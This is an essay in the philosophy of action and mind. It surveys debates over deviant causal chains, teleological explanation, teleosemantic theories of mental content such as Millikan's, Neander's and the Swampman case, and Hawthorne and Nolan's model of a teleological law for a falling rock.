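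Alfred Mele, an American defender of causal theories, describes agents whose nervous systems let them move only when an intention starts the signals to their muscles. Any outside interference shuts the system down, so an unnerved climber built this way would not drop anyone. Mele admits that he has stipulated this arrangement and leaves open whether human beings are built the same way. His example shows that the causal conditions for action could be met without deviance, but not what those conditions are for human beings.

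McDonnell argues in *The Deviance in Deviant Causal Chains* that three well-known deviant chains violate Stephen Yablo's principle that a cause should be proportional to its effect, meaning specific enough to produce it but no more specific than necessary. The principle might apply to the climber in this way. Any sufficiently alarming thought would have loosened his grip, so his particular desire to be rid of his companion was more specific than the effect required. When a climber lets go on purpose, by contrast, what he does depends closely on what he wants.

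Davidson had once expected to define "the right way" without circularity. By 1973 he despaired of doing so, but he still believed that reasons cause actions. *On deviant causal chains* likewise argues that causal theorists do not need a general criterion of deviance. Barry (2009), in *Intentional Action, Deviance, and Causation*, explains why this position is consistent. The claim that explanations by purpose are causal is weaker than the claim that we can define purpose in other terms, and only the stronger claim needs a criterion of deviance. Davidson thought his theory still showed that actions involve nothing beyond desires, beliefs, movements and the relations between them. That may be enough for a naturalist but not for a reductive account, because "in the right way" might turn out to mean "in the way that someone carries out a purpose".

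### "In order to" without causes

George Wilson, whose main book on the subject appeared in 1989, concluded that the attempt at reduction had failed and that we should take purposes at face value. *Wilson's teleological alternative to causalism* (Speaks 2004) explains his proposal, which replaces Davidson's claim that a desire causes an action with the claim that the agent performs the action for the purpose of satisfying the desire. Davidson could reply that this restates what he was trying to analyse. He had asked what makes one reason, rather than another, the reason for which someone acts, and saying that the person acts for the purpose it supplies seems to repeat the question.

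Wilson also holds that someone who acts for an end intends this particular movement to bring the end about. Suppose a student who gets up early wants to be in class on time and knows that getting up early will achieve this, but that is not why she gets up. She has a general desire and a general belief, but she does not intend this particular act of getting up to get her to class on time. Wilson can therefore distinguish the reason she acts on from one she merely has, without citing a cause. He can treat the climber in the same way, since the climber does not intend the slipping of his hands to rid him of his companion.

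Barry argues that deviant chains are as much a problem for Wilson as for Davidson. In his example, a terrible basketball player called Andy throws the ball wildly, intending that very throw to score. The ball veers off, but an onlooker falls over laughing and hits a switch that starts a fan, which blows the ball into the hoop. Andy intended his throw to score and it did, but he didn't score intentionally. Wilson could answer that Andy still threw the ball *in order to* score, which is all Wilson's account of purpose has to explain. This reply seems right, but a causal theorist can say the same about the man who fired the gun. Wilson does better on the climber, but only by relying on a kind of intention that he does not analyse further. Speaks points out that this intention includes the agent's conscious direction of the movement towards its objective, which is close to what we wanted to understand.

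Sehon (2008), in *Teleology and Degrees of Freedom*, puts a similar view more simply, saying that we explain behaviour by citing the state of affairs towards which the agent was directing it. Walden's *Teleological Realism*, a review of Sehon's earlier book of the same name, takes an example from Homer. Telemachus goes to Sparta because he wants to find his father, Odysseus, and believes that Menelaus can help. Davidson would treat the desire and the belief as causes of the journey, whereas Sehon treats them as facts that help us work out what the journey was for.

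Sehon thinks we work out an agent's goal by asking what would make the behaviour rational. According to a review of his 2016 book, *Free Will and Action Explanation*, in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, he judges a proposed goal by how appropriate the behaviour is for achieving it, given the agent's circumstances and beliefs, and by whether the goal has value for the agent. Facts about an agent's goals must also support claims about what the agent would have done in other circumstances, for example that Telemachus would have gone to Pylos if Menelaus had lived there. Sehon also holds that rationality and agency come in degrees, so something whose behaviour systematically makes no sense in the light of any goals is to that extent not an agent.

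Sehon can use this method to answer Davidson's challenge. To find out why the poisoner acted, we ask what he would have done if a doctor had cured Charles's pain. If he would have poisoned Charles anyway, mercy was probably not his purpose. But such tests can mislead. The review describes Joe, who turns up his radio either to annoy his wife or to scare the cat. Even if he would have turned it up with his wife out, he may still have done it to annoy her, because in her absence he might have acted for a different reason. Reductive accounts of goals faced the same difficulty with the dog that would have stayed in if it had felt the cold.

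Sehon says that facts about goals make these conditionals true, and that nothing more basic makes it true that someone has a goal. He therefore does not need the conditionals to define goals. But his answer leaves unexplained how goals are connected with the body. In *Interpretative Explanations*, Schueler presents the puzzle that explanations of action seem to be teleological, yet an action often consists of events, such as muscle contractions, that have ordinary causal explanations when we describe them physically. Sehon has to hold that Telemachus travelled to Sparta in order to find Odysseus, regardless of what caused his legs to move.

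### Norm and the Martians

Mele devised a case to test this claim. A man called Norm intends to climb a ladder and fetch his hat from the roof. Martians read his mind, paralyse him and then use electrical jolts to move his body up the ladder exactly as he intended to move it. If they see any sign that he is about to change his mind, they give back control at once. Norm's movements make sense given his goal, and his body would have stopped if he had decided to stop. Sehon's account therefore seems to imply that Norm is climbing the ladder, but Mele thinks that Norm is not acting at all.

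Sehon argues that the implication is correct. He says that if Norm had intended to pull a trigger and the Martians had moved his finger, we would hold him responsible for the killing. The reviewer replies that we would do so only if we already thought that pulling the trigger was Norm's action. Sehon's other argument concerns Jane, whose right index finger is paralysed. Doctors install a device in her brain that detects when she is about to move the finger, and a computer then moves it as she planned. Sehon says that we would treat these movements like any of her others. The reviewer disputes this too, with the example of a woman whose whole body depends on such a device, and claims that when her hand rises, it is the computer that raises it.

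Sehon seems right about Jane. Her device does the job of a damaged nerve, and a person who uses it to press a doorbell has rung the bell. The Martians differ from the device because they decide, on each occasion, whether to go along with what Norm wants. Someone who thinks this matters will deny that Norm acts. But Sehon cannot easily recognise the difference, because Norm would have climbed the ladder by himself if the Martians had lost interest. His goal, the sense his movements make and what he would have done in other circumstances are the same with or without the Martians, and only the actual cause of his movements differs.

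The reviewer proposed a variation in which the Martians take over before Norm has any thought of climbing. Sehon agrees that Norm is not acting in this case. Norm would be baffled to find himself on the ladder, so the goal of climbing it does not make good sense of his whole state of mind. The reviewer then supposes that Norm wants to climb but does not yet intend to, and asks how adding a desire could turn the same jolts into an action. Bafflement also does not reliably show that someone was not acting, since people sometimes absent-mindedly walk to the kitchen and are surprised to find that they went there because of the smell of baking.

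Norm's case is no easier for the causal theory. His intention causes his movements through the Martians, and the movements depend closely on what he intends, so a test of proportionality would not obviously exclude them as actions. A causal theorist who denies that he acts must again say that the cause did not work in the right way. Löhrer (2006), in *Abweichende Kausalketten, abwegige Handlungsverläufe und die Rückkehr teleologischer Handlungserklärungen*, calls the dispute a stalemate because causal theorists have no causal account of deviance and their opponents have trouble with counterfactual situations.

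One response is to treat causes and purposes as compatible. Stout (1991), in *The Teleological Explanation of Action*, proposes that an action results from a causal process that adapts what it produces to whatever it would be rational to do. The climber's trembling is not such a process, because it would have loosened his grip even if letting go had been a poor way to save himself. This condition is more definite than "in the right way". It resembles plasticity and persistence, but replaces the fixed outcome with a standard of rationality, which a strict reductionist would still have to explain without mentioning ends.

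### What we do and what happens to us

Davidson asked which events in a person's life are things she does and which merely happen to her. In *Intentional Actions and Final Causes*, Ferenc Huoranszki (2023) argues that we cannot draw this distinction by appealing to efficient causes. When a doctor taps a patient's knee, the patient's own nerves and muscles move his leg, but the kick is not intentional, even if he was hoping the leg would move. Socrates stayed in Athens intentionally, although staying required no movement. Huoranszki also rejects the appeal to an inner act of will, because he thinks we can will only to *do* something, such as move a table, and cannot simply will that the table should move. An act of will therefore already has an intentional action as its object, so it cannot be what makes the action intentional.

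Huoranszki's positive account starts from an example of Aristotle's. A creditor goes to the market to sell tickets and happens to meet a man who owes him money, and the man pays. The creditor wanted his money back, and his trip caused him to get it, but he did not go for the sake of getting it, so the repayment was in this sense an accident even though it had causes. Huoranszki concludes that something merely happens to us when it does not happen for the sake of an end, whatever caused it. On his view, the end belongs to the behaviour, and the agent need not have it in mind beforehand. He takes the causal theory to require that spiders and bees act only because they first represent their goals, which he finds incredible.

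These cases do more damage to theories that make the agent, or an act of will, the source of action than to Davidson's theory. Davidson can say that the creditor's desire for his money did not cause the trip, that the patient's hope did not cause the kick, and that Socrates' judgement about what was right kept him in his cell. The spider is a better objection, though a causal theorist could reply that the spider has a simple kind of desire or does not act for reasons at all.

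Huoranszki also acknowledges that having an end does not distinguish actions from everything else that goes on in a living body. A runner sweats in order to cool down, and her heart beats in order to supply her cells with oxygen, but she does neither intentionally. He replies that people who act intentionally also *try* to do what they do, meaning that they do what they can in the circumstances in order to do it. Trying need not be a mental event before the movement. A spider tries to spin its web even if someone sweeps the web away, and pressing a button can be an attempt to save a document. Nobody ordinarily tries to sweat, but the reason seems to be that the body sweats without the runner's direction, and so the notion of trying relies on a distinction between an agent and the processes inside her.

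### Agents and simpler systems

This raises the question of whether to explain agents or goals first. If only agents can have goals, as Nahas argued against the cybernetic tradition, we must explain what an agent is before we can explain goals. On this view, a runner's sweating has an end only because it serves the runner. If systems that are not agents can also have goals, agents might develop from these simpler systems.

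Babcock and McShea take the second view in *Agency as Internal Control*. They imagine two swimmers moving away from a beach. A rip current carries one out against her will, while the other is swimming away from the noise of some children. On their field theory, in which a larger structure surrounds a thing and directs it, both movements have a goal. Only the second swimmer acts as an agent, because structures inside her, which they identify with her wants, mainly direct her movement. Similarly, a bacterium swimming towards food controls the flagellum that drives it, whereas a rock falling down a well controls no part of itself. Agency increases with the number and depth of the levels of control within a system.

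This explains how agents could develop gradually out of things that are not agents, but it does less to identify what a person does. The system that makes a runner sweat is also inside her and regulates her own parts, and the climber's nerves are as much his own as his wants are. Babcock and McShea could accept that an *organism* is directing itself when it sweats, but that would still not explain why the runner is responsible for her running and not for her sweating.

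Butterfill (2001), in *Two Kinds of Purposive Action*, suggests that part of the trouble is the assumption that all purposive action has the same explanation. He distinguishes actions that people perform without awareness of reasons from those they perform because they are aware of reasons. A toddler walking to her mother may be an example of the first kind, and a traveller changing trains to reach London an example of the second. If so, Davidson's theory could be right about the traveller without implying that every spider reasons, and Huoranszki could be right that a spider's behaviour has an end the spider does not represent. Agents who consider reasons could then have developed from creatures that merely pursue goals, but only if something in those simpler creatures can develop into thoughts about their goals.

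## Explaining what thoughts are about by biological function, since 1984

On Davidson's account, a traveller boards the wrong plane because he wants to be in England. This explanation works only if the desire is about England, and a naturalist has to say how a brain state can be about anything. Philosophers call the property of being about something *intentionality*. Desires are especially hard to explain because people want things that do not exist yet and may never exist.

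The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* (2004) describes an argument by the American philosopher Roderick Chisholm that no physical relation could explain what a thought is about. If the sun shines on a garden, both must exist, but a boy can hope to meet a unicorn although there are no unicorns. Buridan had raised a similar objection to final causes. Davidson avoids the objection by citing the desire as the cause instead of its object, but it applies again when we ask what connects the desire to its object.

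A theory of what thoughts are about needs to separate what a mental state is supposed to respond to from what merely sets it off. If a state represented whatever causes it, no one could ever be mistaken, because each mistake would change the meaning of the thought. Suppose Joan glimpses a small fox and takes it for a cat. Foxes are now among the causes of the state she is in, so the state would mean "cat or small fox" and Joan would be right.

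A thing can have a biological function even when it fails to perform it, as a diseased heart is still supposed to pump. *Teleosemantics* is the programme of explaining what mental states represent by the functions of the systems that produce or use them. Ruth Millikan and the British philosopher David Papineau published versions in 1984, and Fred Dretske and Karen Neander developed others. Most versions take a thing's function to be the effect for which natural selection, or a similar process such as learning, favoured it.

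### What a signal is supposed to indicate

Dretske began with the way one event carries information about another. A ringing doorbell indicates that someone is at the door if, in that neighbourhood, it never rings otherwise. More exactly, R indicates C if C is the case and the probability of C given R is 1, as long as certain background conditions hold. False indication is therefore impossible. Dretske proposed that a state *represents* C if its function is to indicate C. A state can fail to perform its function, so a representation can be false.

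He tested this on marine bacteria that cannot tolerate oxygen. They contain tiny magnets that pull them towards magnetic north, and so down into sediment with little oxygen. If someone holds a bar magnet nearby, the bacteria swim up and die. Whether they have made a mistake depends on how we describe the magnets' function. The magnets have misled them if their function is to indicate where there is no oxygen, but have worked perfectly if it is to indicate the direction of the local magnetic field. Natural selection favoured the magnets because they indicated where there was no oxygen by indicating the field's direction, so it does not determine which description is correct.

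Dretske responded by requiring that a creature be able to keep learning new ways to detect the same distant thing, so that what it represents could not be a fixed list of nearby signals. An earlier version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry gives Barry Loewer's reply that learning stops at death, so the list is fixed after all. The requirement also seems to imply that the senses animals have from birth cannot be mistaken, and Dretske later gave it up as a general condition.

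Millikan looks instead at how a system uses a signal. When a beaver senses danger, it slaps the water with its tail, and other beavers dive. On this account, the splash means that there is danger at that place and time, because that is what had to be true for diving to help earlier beavers survive.

Unlike Dretske's indicators, such a signal can be false most of the time. Suppose a needless dive harms a beaver a hundredth as much as ignoring a real threat. Diving then benefits beavers on average as long as more than one splash in a hundred is a true alarm. Even if the rest are false, a splash still means danger because only the true alarms explain why beavers respond to it.

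### Desires for what does not exist

Papineau's version bears most directly on purposes, because it starts with desires. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he holds that a desire is for whatever result it was selected for producing. The selection may have happened over many generations or through rewards within one person's life. A belief's content is then, roughly, the condition that guarantees that actions based on the belief will satisfy the desires it works with. For example, a man goes to the fridge because of a desire for food and a certain belief. Going there will satisfy the desire if there is food in the fridge, so the belief is that there is food in the fridge.

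A man can want food even if the fridge is empty, because what he wants depends on what such desires brought about in the past. Teleosemantics can therefore answer Chisholm without requiring the absent meal to stand in any relation to the man's brain. It also supplies what Davidson's theory of action left out, at least for ends that people have often reached before.

Other desires have no such past. The earlier Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry gives the example of wanting to dance around a magnolia tree under bright stars with two carrots for horns, which probably nobody has ever wanted before. A desire for sunny weather is common, but it has never made the sun shine. Papineau can reply that once ordinary beliefs and desires have contents, so do the concepts within them, and people can combine these concepts in new ways, as they could build the idea of a unicorn from those of a horse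 and a horn. The same reply could cover scientists searching for an element that does not exist, a case that defeated definitions of goals by what a system would do. The scientists could be looking for something that would meet a description they understand.

The reply has to work for every desire with no useful history, and it is more convincing for desires about carrots than for desires about democracy or quarks. Philosophers disagree about which concepts are simple and how the others depend on them. Teleosemantics therefore gives a clear account of wanting food, but its account of wanting justice has yet to be worked out.

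### What the frog's signal means

A frog flicks out its tongue at anything small, dark and moving, and this usually gets it a fly. The signal in its visual system that triggers the tongue might mean that there is a fly, food, or something small, dark and moving. Jerry Fodor, an American philosopher, argued in 1990 that the signal's function cannot determine which of these it means. Suppose that, where the frog lives, all flies and only flies are small, dark and moving. Snapping at flies is then exactly as useful as snapping at small, dark, moving things.

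One response is that natural selection favours a trait only *for* effects that help to spread it, as it favoured hearts for pumping and not for thumping. This does not resolve the frog's case, because the frog's ancestors got food by responding to small, dark, moving things. Both the look of the prey and its food value helped the visual system to spread, so neither is incidental, as the thumping is.

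On Millikan's theory, which of the possible meanings the frog's signal has depends on the function of the tongue-flicking mechanism, which is to feed the frog. The mechanism fed the frog's ancestors only when there was food in front of them. The food did not have to be a fly, or to be dark. The signal therefore means that there is frog food at that place and time.

Neander asks instead what the visual system has the function of *responding* to, where responding to something means changing state because of it. A frog's eyes and brain cannot respond to nutritional value, so natural selection cannot have favoured them for doing so. On this account, the signal therefore means that something small, dark and moving is there. The light the fly reflects also causes the signal, but Neander excludes it because the system responds to the light as a means of responding to the fly.

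If an experimenter flicks a black pellet past the frog, the signal is false on Millikan's theory and true on Neander's. Neander's theory still allows for error, as when frogs with damage to the thalamus, a part of the brain, try to catch an experimenter's hand or even their own legs, which are not small, dark, moving things of the right sort. Neander argues that her theory fits the science of vision, in which an animal's brain registers the surface features of objects before anything deeper.

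Critics of Millikan say that her method puts too much into a signal's content. A frog gained nothing from eating a diseased fly or one with a hungry crow beside it, so perhaps the signal should mean "uninfected food with no crow nearby". Millikan replies that nothing reaching the frog's eye carries information about infections or crows, whereas size, colour and movement do carry information about food. This is reasonable, but it makes the content depend partly on what the eye can detect, which brings her view closer to Neander's.

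Neander's theory has the opposite limitation. It does not extend to thoughts about the future, because future events do not cause present thoughts about them. This does not refute the theory, which Neander applies only to perception, but explaining purposes requires understanding desires for things in the future.

Pietroski described another case in 1992 involving imaginary creatures called the kimu. A mutation makes some of them able to see red, which they enjoy, so they climb a hill each morning to look at the sunrise or at red flowers. The climb happens to keep them away from predators called snorf, which hunt in the valley at dawn, and the mutation spreads only for that reason. Millikan's theory implies that the kimu's inner state means "no snorf this way" and does not represent red at all. But these kimu would also hurry towards a red flag planted in a crowd of snorf.

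It is natural to say that the *function* of the climb is to avoid snorf, but that the kimu climb *in order to* see something red. People are often in the same position. Someone can want sex without wanting babies, even if babies are the reason natural selection favoured the desire. Carolyn Price defends Millikan by arguing that avoiding snorf is a better reason for climbing a hill than seeing red. But the kimu need not have good reasons, and their behaviour around the flag is evidence against her view. Papineau's theory might do better if each kimu learned to climb because the sight of red rewarded it. The desire would then get its content from those rewards rather than from the survival of the kimu's ancestors.

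### Swampman

In 1987 Davidson imagined that particles collide by chance and form an exact physical duplicate of him, now known as Swampman. If Swampman took his place, Davidson's family would not notice. But Swampman has no ancestors and has learned nothing. If functions require a history of selection, his organs have no functions, and on most versions of teleosemantics his brain states are not about anything. On those versions, when he walks to the kitchen, he does not want dinner or believe that there is food there.

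Most people find this incredible. Neander replied that in real life nothing so intricate arises without selection or design, so we habitually see functions wherever we see such complexity, and the habit misleads us here. In a parallel example from Dretske, a storm in a junkyard happens to assemble a copy of his old car, except that the needle on its "fuel gauge" does not move with the level in the tank. Nobody made the gauge to measure fuel, so it has not failed to do anything, even though we want to call it broken.

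This is more persuasive about gauges than about minds. If Swampman's brain is exactly like Davidson's, many philosophers think he must have the same conscious experiences. When he has a sensation of red, it presumably seems to him that something is red, and this looks like a state that is about something. Dretske would deny that Swampman is conscious. Others, including Papineau in recent work, separate consciousness from intentionality, so that Swampman could have sensations without representing anything.

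Millikan and Neander also questioned whether such intuitions are evidence. People who didn't know water's chemistry might have wrongly thought that a liquid of a different composition could be water. Similarly, intentionality might turn out to be a history of selection. Papineau makes the weaker claim that intentionality consists in selection in the actual world, even if a merely possible Swampman would have thoughts without it. Schulte objects that a theory cannot reduce intentionality to selection while allowing that one could exist without the other. This objection seems right, so a strict reductionist should side with Millikan.

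Her position also raises a problem for an account of purpose. From his first minute, Swampman would walk round a chair to reach the fridge and try a cupboard if the fridge was empty. His behaviour is plastic and persistent, so by Nagel's or Kodaj's standard he has goals. Millikan's supporters could accept that he has goals and deny only that he thinks about them. They would then have to explain why his search for food is so different from Davidson's when every step is the same. But if learning can create functions, the difference would not last, because Swampman's successes would soon begin to give him a history of his own.

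### Is the explanation circular?

Teleosemantics explains purposes by desires, desires by functions, and functions by selection. This explanation would be circular if functions depended on minds. A thermostat's dial represents 20 degrees because people designed it to, so the functions of artefacts cannot explain what people's own thoughts represent. Millikan sometimes writes of "biological purpose", but on her theory natural selection has no aims, so the explanation is not circular.

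Bence Nanay raised a different worry about circularity, which the earlier Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry reports. If we classify something as a heart by its function, and work out its function from the history of hearts, each step presupposes the other. Neander and Alex Rosenberg answered that we can trace a line of inheritance without knowing what anything in it is for, and then divide the line wherever selection for a certain effect starts or stops. A part has that effect as its function if it belongs to a stretch in which there was selection for the effect.

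The programme is not circular, but it inherits every dispute about functions. If the first useful mutation has no function, the first animal with a new kind of inner signal represents nothing by it. In *Whose purposes?*, González de Prado Salas argues that the purposes evolution supplies belong to lineages, not to individual organisms, so they cannot ground an organism's own intentionality. The kimu illustrate the worry, since avoiding snorf helps perpetuate their lineage, but what each kimu cares about is seeing red.

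Teleosemantics could adopt a different theory of function. On Nanay's own theory, roughly, a trait has the function of doing whatever *would* contribute to the organism's fitness. Gualtiero Piccinini defines functions as regular contributions to biological goals such as survival and reproduction. Both theories reduce the dependence on history that makes Swampman a problem. But if functions depend on goals, as Piccinini and Tugby think, someone has to explain these goals without mentioning thoughts, or the explanation will be circular after all.

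### Norms from the present

In *Sensorimotor teleology and goal-directedness*, Barandiaran and Rama (2025) base function on how an organism maintains itself now, rather than on its ancestry. They extend the organizational theory of function from organs to habits. A habit maintains itself because performing it strengthens the conditions that produce it. A single habit is more like a parasite than a person, but an animal has a web of habits that rely on one another. Reaching for a fridge handle, for instance, relies on the legs to support the body. On this view, behaviour can go wrong by failing to fit with the animal's other habits.

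Barandiaran and Rama describe a goal as an *attractor*, a state towards which a system tends to settle from many starting points, as a marble settles at the bottom of a bowl. They recognise that being an attractor is not enough. If every state a system ends up in were its goal, the system could never fail, and the main goal of every animal would be to die. So they add that a goal stops attracting the animal once it is reached, and they set conditions on the whole course of the behaviour. The goal must shape how the behaviour begins and how it adjusts to disturbances and obstacles. After success, the animal must move on to something else. After failure, it must try again in a way that is sensitive to the goal, or give up and turn to another. A washing machine stuck on one programme does neither. Death also fails these conditions, because the animal does nothing afterwards.

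Their main example is an experiment with infants aged 8 to 12 months. An adult hides a toy at place A, and the infant finds it. After at least three rounds, the adult hides the toy at place B while the infant watches. A few seconds later, the infant reaches for A again. Barandiaran and Rama, following earlier psychologists, say that the memory of past movements draws the infant to A while the short-term memory of seeing the toy draws it to B. The error is a lack of coordination between these tendencies. Infants look more at the people around them just after a wrong search, which suggests that they expected to find the toy.

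The example shows how an organism's present state might make something an error for *it*, which its ancestry does not obviously do. But a conflict between two tendencies does not determine which of them is mistaken. Reaching for A is the error only because the infant wants the toy and not another turn at A, and we still need to know what makes that its goal. Barandiaran and Rama say they address the teleological half of teleosemantics and hope to be useful to different theories of the other half.

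The gap is wider for ends that no longer exist. They mention a musician who keeps training to play in a famous concert hall that has been demolished, and say that the hall can still act as an attractor. Her habits might be the same if she dreamed of another hall, so her thought, not her habits, picks out this one. Their approach does handle Swampman better than accounts based on ancestry. They discussed this case in a 2021 seminar, *An organismic path for teleosemantics from biological to cognitive autonomy*. If norms depend on present organisation, a duplicate with the right organisation could presumably have goals at once.

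### Klima's scholastic alternative

Gyula Klima (2023), in *Teleology, Intentionality, Naturalism*, agrees with Davidson that a person's ends depend on her thoughts, but denies that we can reduce those thoughts to anything physical. When someone pours water into a glass, the water pushes out the air. This is a result of her action but not its end, unless she means to displace the air, as in an experiment. The agent's intention makes a result an end. In Klima's terms, the end is the *intentional object* of her decision, and it can play this role before it exists because a final cause, unlike an efficient one, need not be actual.

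How a person thinks of her end matters too. Oedipus wanted to marry Jocasta and did not want to marry his mother, although they were the same woman. Medieval philosophers called the aspect under which the mind represents an object its *ratio*, and Klima argues that we cannot identify a person's end without it. He doubts that a description of the brain could take its place. Someone who has the same thought in two languages will have different brain activity each time. Even if neuroscientists found a pattern common to both, they could not tell from it alone what she was thinking, just as someone without the code cannot read the contents of a hard drive from its magnetic patterns.

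This is a good argument against the view that intentions can be read off a brain scan, but Millikan does not hold that view. Her theory already implies that only Davidson has thoughts, even though Swampman's brain is identical to his. In her view, history serves as the code. Oedipus is a harder case, because bringing about a marriage to Jocasta is bringing about a marriage to his mother, and no history of selection could favour one over the other. Teleosemantics is mainly a theory of what thoughts refer to, so it needs a supplement here. Its defenders can say that Oedipus had two mental representations of the same woman, which had different roles in his reasoning.

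Klima extends his account to things that do not think. A circuit breaker trips because of an overload, but it trips in order to prevent a fire only because an electrician installed it for that purpose. He holds that a process without a will has an end in so far as it serves the end of an agent with a will. If this is the only way such a process can have an end, an acorn has one only if someone intends it to become an oak, as Aquinas believed. Teleosemantics cannot accept this, because it needs hearts and eyes to have functions before anyone has intentions.

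## Hawthorne and Nolan's model of a teleological law, 2006

If a law of nature referred to ends, an acorn or a rock could have an end without anyone intending it. John Hawthorne and Daniel Nolan described a law of this kind in "What Would Teleological Causation Be?", a chapter of Hawthorne's *Metaphysical Essays* (2006). They asked what a world would be like if final causes were basic, so that nothing deeper explained why things moved towards their ends. They wanted an answer that didn't give rocks minds or let future events cause earlier ones.

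The question matters even to someone who is sure that nature contains no teleological causes. Kodaj argues that nobody is entitled to declare teleology dead without a fairly clear idea of what it would be if it existed. He cites a 2020 paper on biology teaching, which warns against students' habit of thinking that a trait arose because of its function. The paper describes one form of this mistake as belief in a force whose intention sets the function as a goal. Kodaj finds this description close to nonsense, and thinks that teachers could explain what nature lacks much better if they had a precise account of teleology.

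He sets three tests for such an account. It should use concepts that present-day metaphysicians understand, capture what it is to be directed at a goal, and describe something physicalists would deny exists. In his view, Hawthorne and Nolan's model passes the first and third tests but does not capture goal-directedness.

### A rock above a bucket

The main example is a rock that seeks the centre of the Earth. The rock "chooses" a path only in the sense that it is disposed to move along that path and not another. Kodaj presents the model in two steps, starting with a simple but incorrect *quickest-route rule*, under which the rock takes a path that brings it to the centre at least as soon as any other path open to it.

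Suppose that a shaft runs down to the Earth's centre and that nothing in this imaginary world can move faster than 1 metre per second. Without a limit, there would always be a faster path and so no fastest one. If the rock goes straight down, it will cover the 6,370 kilometres to the centre in about 74 days.

Now suppose that a bucket 40 centimetres wide hangs in the shaft, with its mouth 3 metres below the rock. A rock that falls into the bucket will never arrive. The quickest route slants towards the rim, about 4 degrees from the vertical, and then continues down past the bucket. It is only 7 millimetres longer than the straight route and delays the rock by less than a hundredth of a second. The quickest-route rule therefore implies that the rock veers off as soon as we release it. The rule does not determine which side of the bucket the rock passes, since all the routes round the rim are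 equally quick. A real rock would fall straight into the bucket, so Hawthorne and Nolan needed a different rule.

Their solution uses the rock's *end-velocity*, which is how fast it is moving towards its end. In Kodaj's statement of the *end-velocity rule*, the rock moves at each moment so that, for some period afterwards, its end-velocity is greater than on any other path the constraints allow. The constraints are the speed limit and the solidity of the bucket.

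The rock has an end-velocity of 1 metre per second if it moves straight down, about 0.998 if it takes the slanting path towards the rim, and 0 if it moves sideways. It therefore goes straight down and lands in the bucket, where it can go no lower. Staying still now gives it an end-velocity of 0, while climbing out would give it −1 because it would be moving away from the centre, so it stays. Climbing out would eventually have brought it closer to the centre, but the rule compares only immediate end-velocities.

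The rule must compare the end-velocities of two paths only from the moment they part. Falling straight down coincides for the first second with falling straight down for one second and then swerving, so neither path has the greater end-velocity during that time. However short a period we consider, some alternative will coincide with the straight path for part of it, so no path has a greater end-velocity than every alternative from the start. When the swerving path turns aside, its end-velocity drops below 1, and the straight path then has the greater end-velocity. Since the rule applies at every moment, it forbids the swerve at the moment when the swerve would occur.

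We can also make the rock fall more realistically by replacing the speed limit with a limit on acceleration of 9.8 metres per second per second. A rock released from rest then gains end-velocity fastest by accelerating straight down. After two seconds it is moving at 19.6 metres per second and has fallen 19.6 metres, as a real rock would without air resistance. Someone who watched only dropped rocks could not tell this world from ours.

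### What the rock does not need

Nothing in the model happens because of a later event. The centre is the end of the rock in the bucket even though the rock will never reach it, which is the kind of case that refuted retrocausation. If someone knocked the bottom out of the bucket, the rock would start moving again in the same direction. The law makes this true, and it applies whether or not the rock ever reaches the centre.

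The rule also does not require the centre to be good for the rock. Aristotle, who thought that an end must be good, would have regarded this as an omission, but Kodaj gives a persuasive counterexample to Aristotle's view. A man called Steve sets out, for no particular reason, to count the blades of grass in his garden. He need not be obsessive or have any use for the number. Counting the grass is plainly his goal, although reaching it would be neither good nor bad.

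It is less clear whether a rock under this law could *fail*. The philosopher Pruss asks us to imagine that, by a miracle, an unsupported rock does not fall. He thinks it natural to say that the rock has failed to do what rocks should do, and he uses the example to defend the view that everything in nature has an end. In Hawthorne and Nolan's world, a hovering rock would break the law, while the rock in the bucket obeys the law but does not reach its end. Neither rock seems to fail in the way a diseased heart does, since the model gives rocks an end but no standard that they ought to meet. Similarly, if a planet left its orbit by a miracle, we would say that something had violated the law of gravity, but we would not have to say that the planet had failed.

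The rock is also bad at getting round obstacles. Suppose that the bucket has a hole in its flat bottom, 10 centimetres from where the rock lands. Rolling towards the hole would bring the rock no nearer to the centre until it reached the hole, so the rock stays where it is. A rat looking for food would soon find the hole. By the standards of plasticity and persistence, Hawthorne and Nolan's rock is hardly more goal-directed than a marble in a bowl. This is deliberate, since the end-velocity rule replaced the quickest-route rule to stop the rock from behaving like a clever animal. But the example shows that a law could refer to an end at the most basic level without producing the flexible behaviour that first led people to believe in ends.

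### Can we rewrite the law without the end?

A sceptic will say that the end in this law is only a manner of speaking. Let d be the rock's distance from the centre. Wherever nothing is in the way, the end-velocity rule is equivalent to "move at 1 metre per second in the direction in which d falls fastest". In symbols,

dx/dt = −∇d(x)

where x is the rock's position and ∇d is the direction and rate of the steepest increase in d. The equation uses only where the rock is now. We can go further and attach an arrow to every point in the shaft, one metre per second long and pointing straight down. The law then becomes "follow the arrow", which mentions neither an end nor a centre, and the rock moves exactly as before.

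The principle of least action also has an equivalent moment-by-moment form, but Hawthorne and Nolan's law is easier to rewrite this way because applying the end-velocity rule never required comparing whole journeys. The end appears in it only as the point from which we measure distance. We can also rewrite the quickest-route rule, by letting T be the time the rock would need from each place by the quickest open route and having the rock move in the direction in which T falls fastest. But the value of T just below the rock's starting point depends on a bucket 3 metres further down. To work out the right direction at each place, we would have to know where the rock is going and what obstacles lie ahead. Hawthorne and Nolan's change made the model more like the fall of real rocks, but it also made the end much easier to remove.

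An example that the philosopher Jonathan Bennett gave in 1976 helps to show when rewriting is damaging. McDonough, who discusses it in defence of Leibniz, describes Stable Lake, which fills an extinct crater in the Yukon. Lilies that cannot survive under water grow just above the waterline, and shellfish that cannot survive in air live just below it. The lake gains water only from rain and loses it only by evaporation. When the lake is higher, its surface is larger and more water evaporates; when it is lower, less does. As a result, the lilies do not drown in a very wet year and the shellfish do not dry out in a very dry one. The lake seems to obey a teleological law that it does whatever is necessary and sufficient to save the wildlife. Bennett called the teleological explanation fraudulent because the single mechanical explanation covers exactly the same cases.

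McDonough replies that Bennett's test is unfair. If an explanation by ends were more useful than an equivalent mechanical one, nobody would conclude that the mechanical one was a fraud, so the existence of an equivalent should not discredit the explanation by ends. He argues that the lake example fails because the lake's behaviour does not depend on its supposed goal. If someone destroyed all the lilies and shellfish, the water would rise and fall just as before. He contrasts the lake with a hanging chain, which settles into the shape that brings its links as low as possible overall. If we replace some links with heavier ones, the chain changes shape but still hangs as low as it can.

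A more important difference between the example and the rock is that evaporation is a mechanism that explains why the generalisation about wildlife holds, whereas the arrows in the shaft do not explain why the rock moves towards the centre. They are only another record of the fact that it does. Hawthorne and Nolan stipulate that nothing underlies the law in their world, so a sceptic who rewrites the law has restated it without finding a deeper law that explains it.

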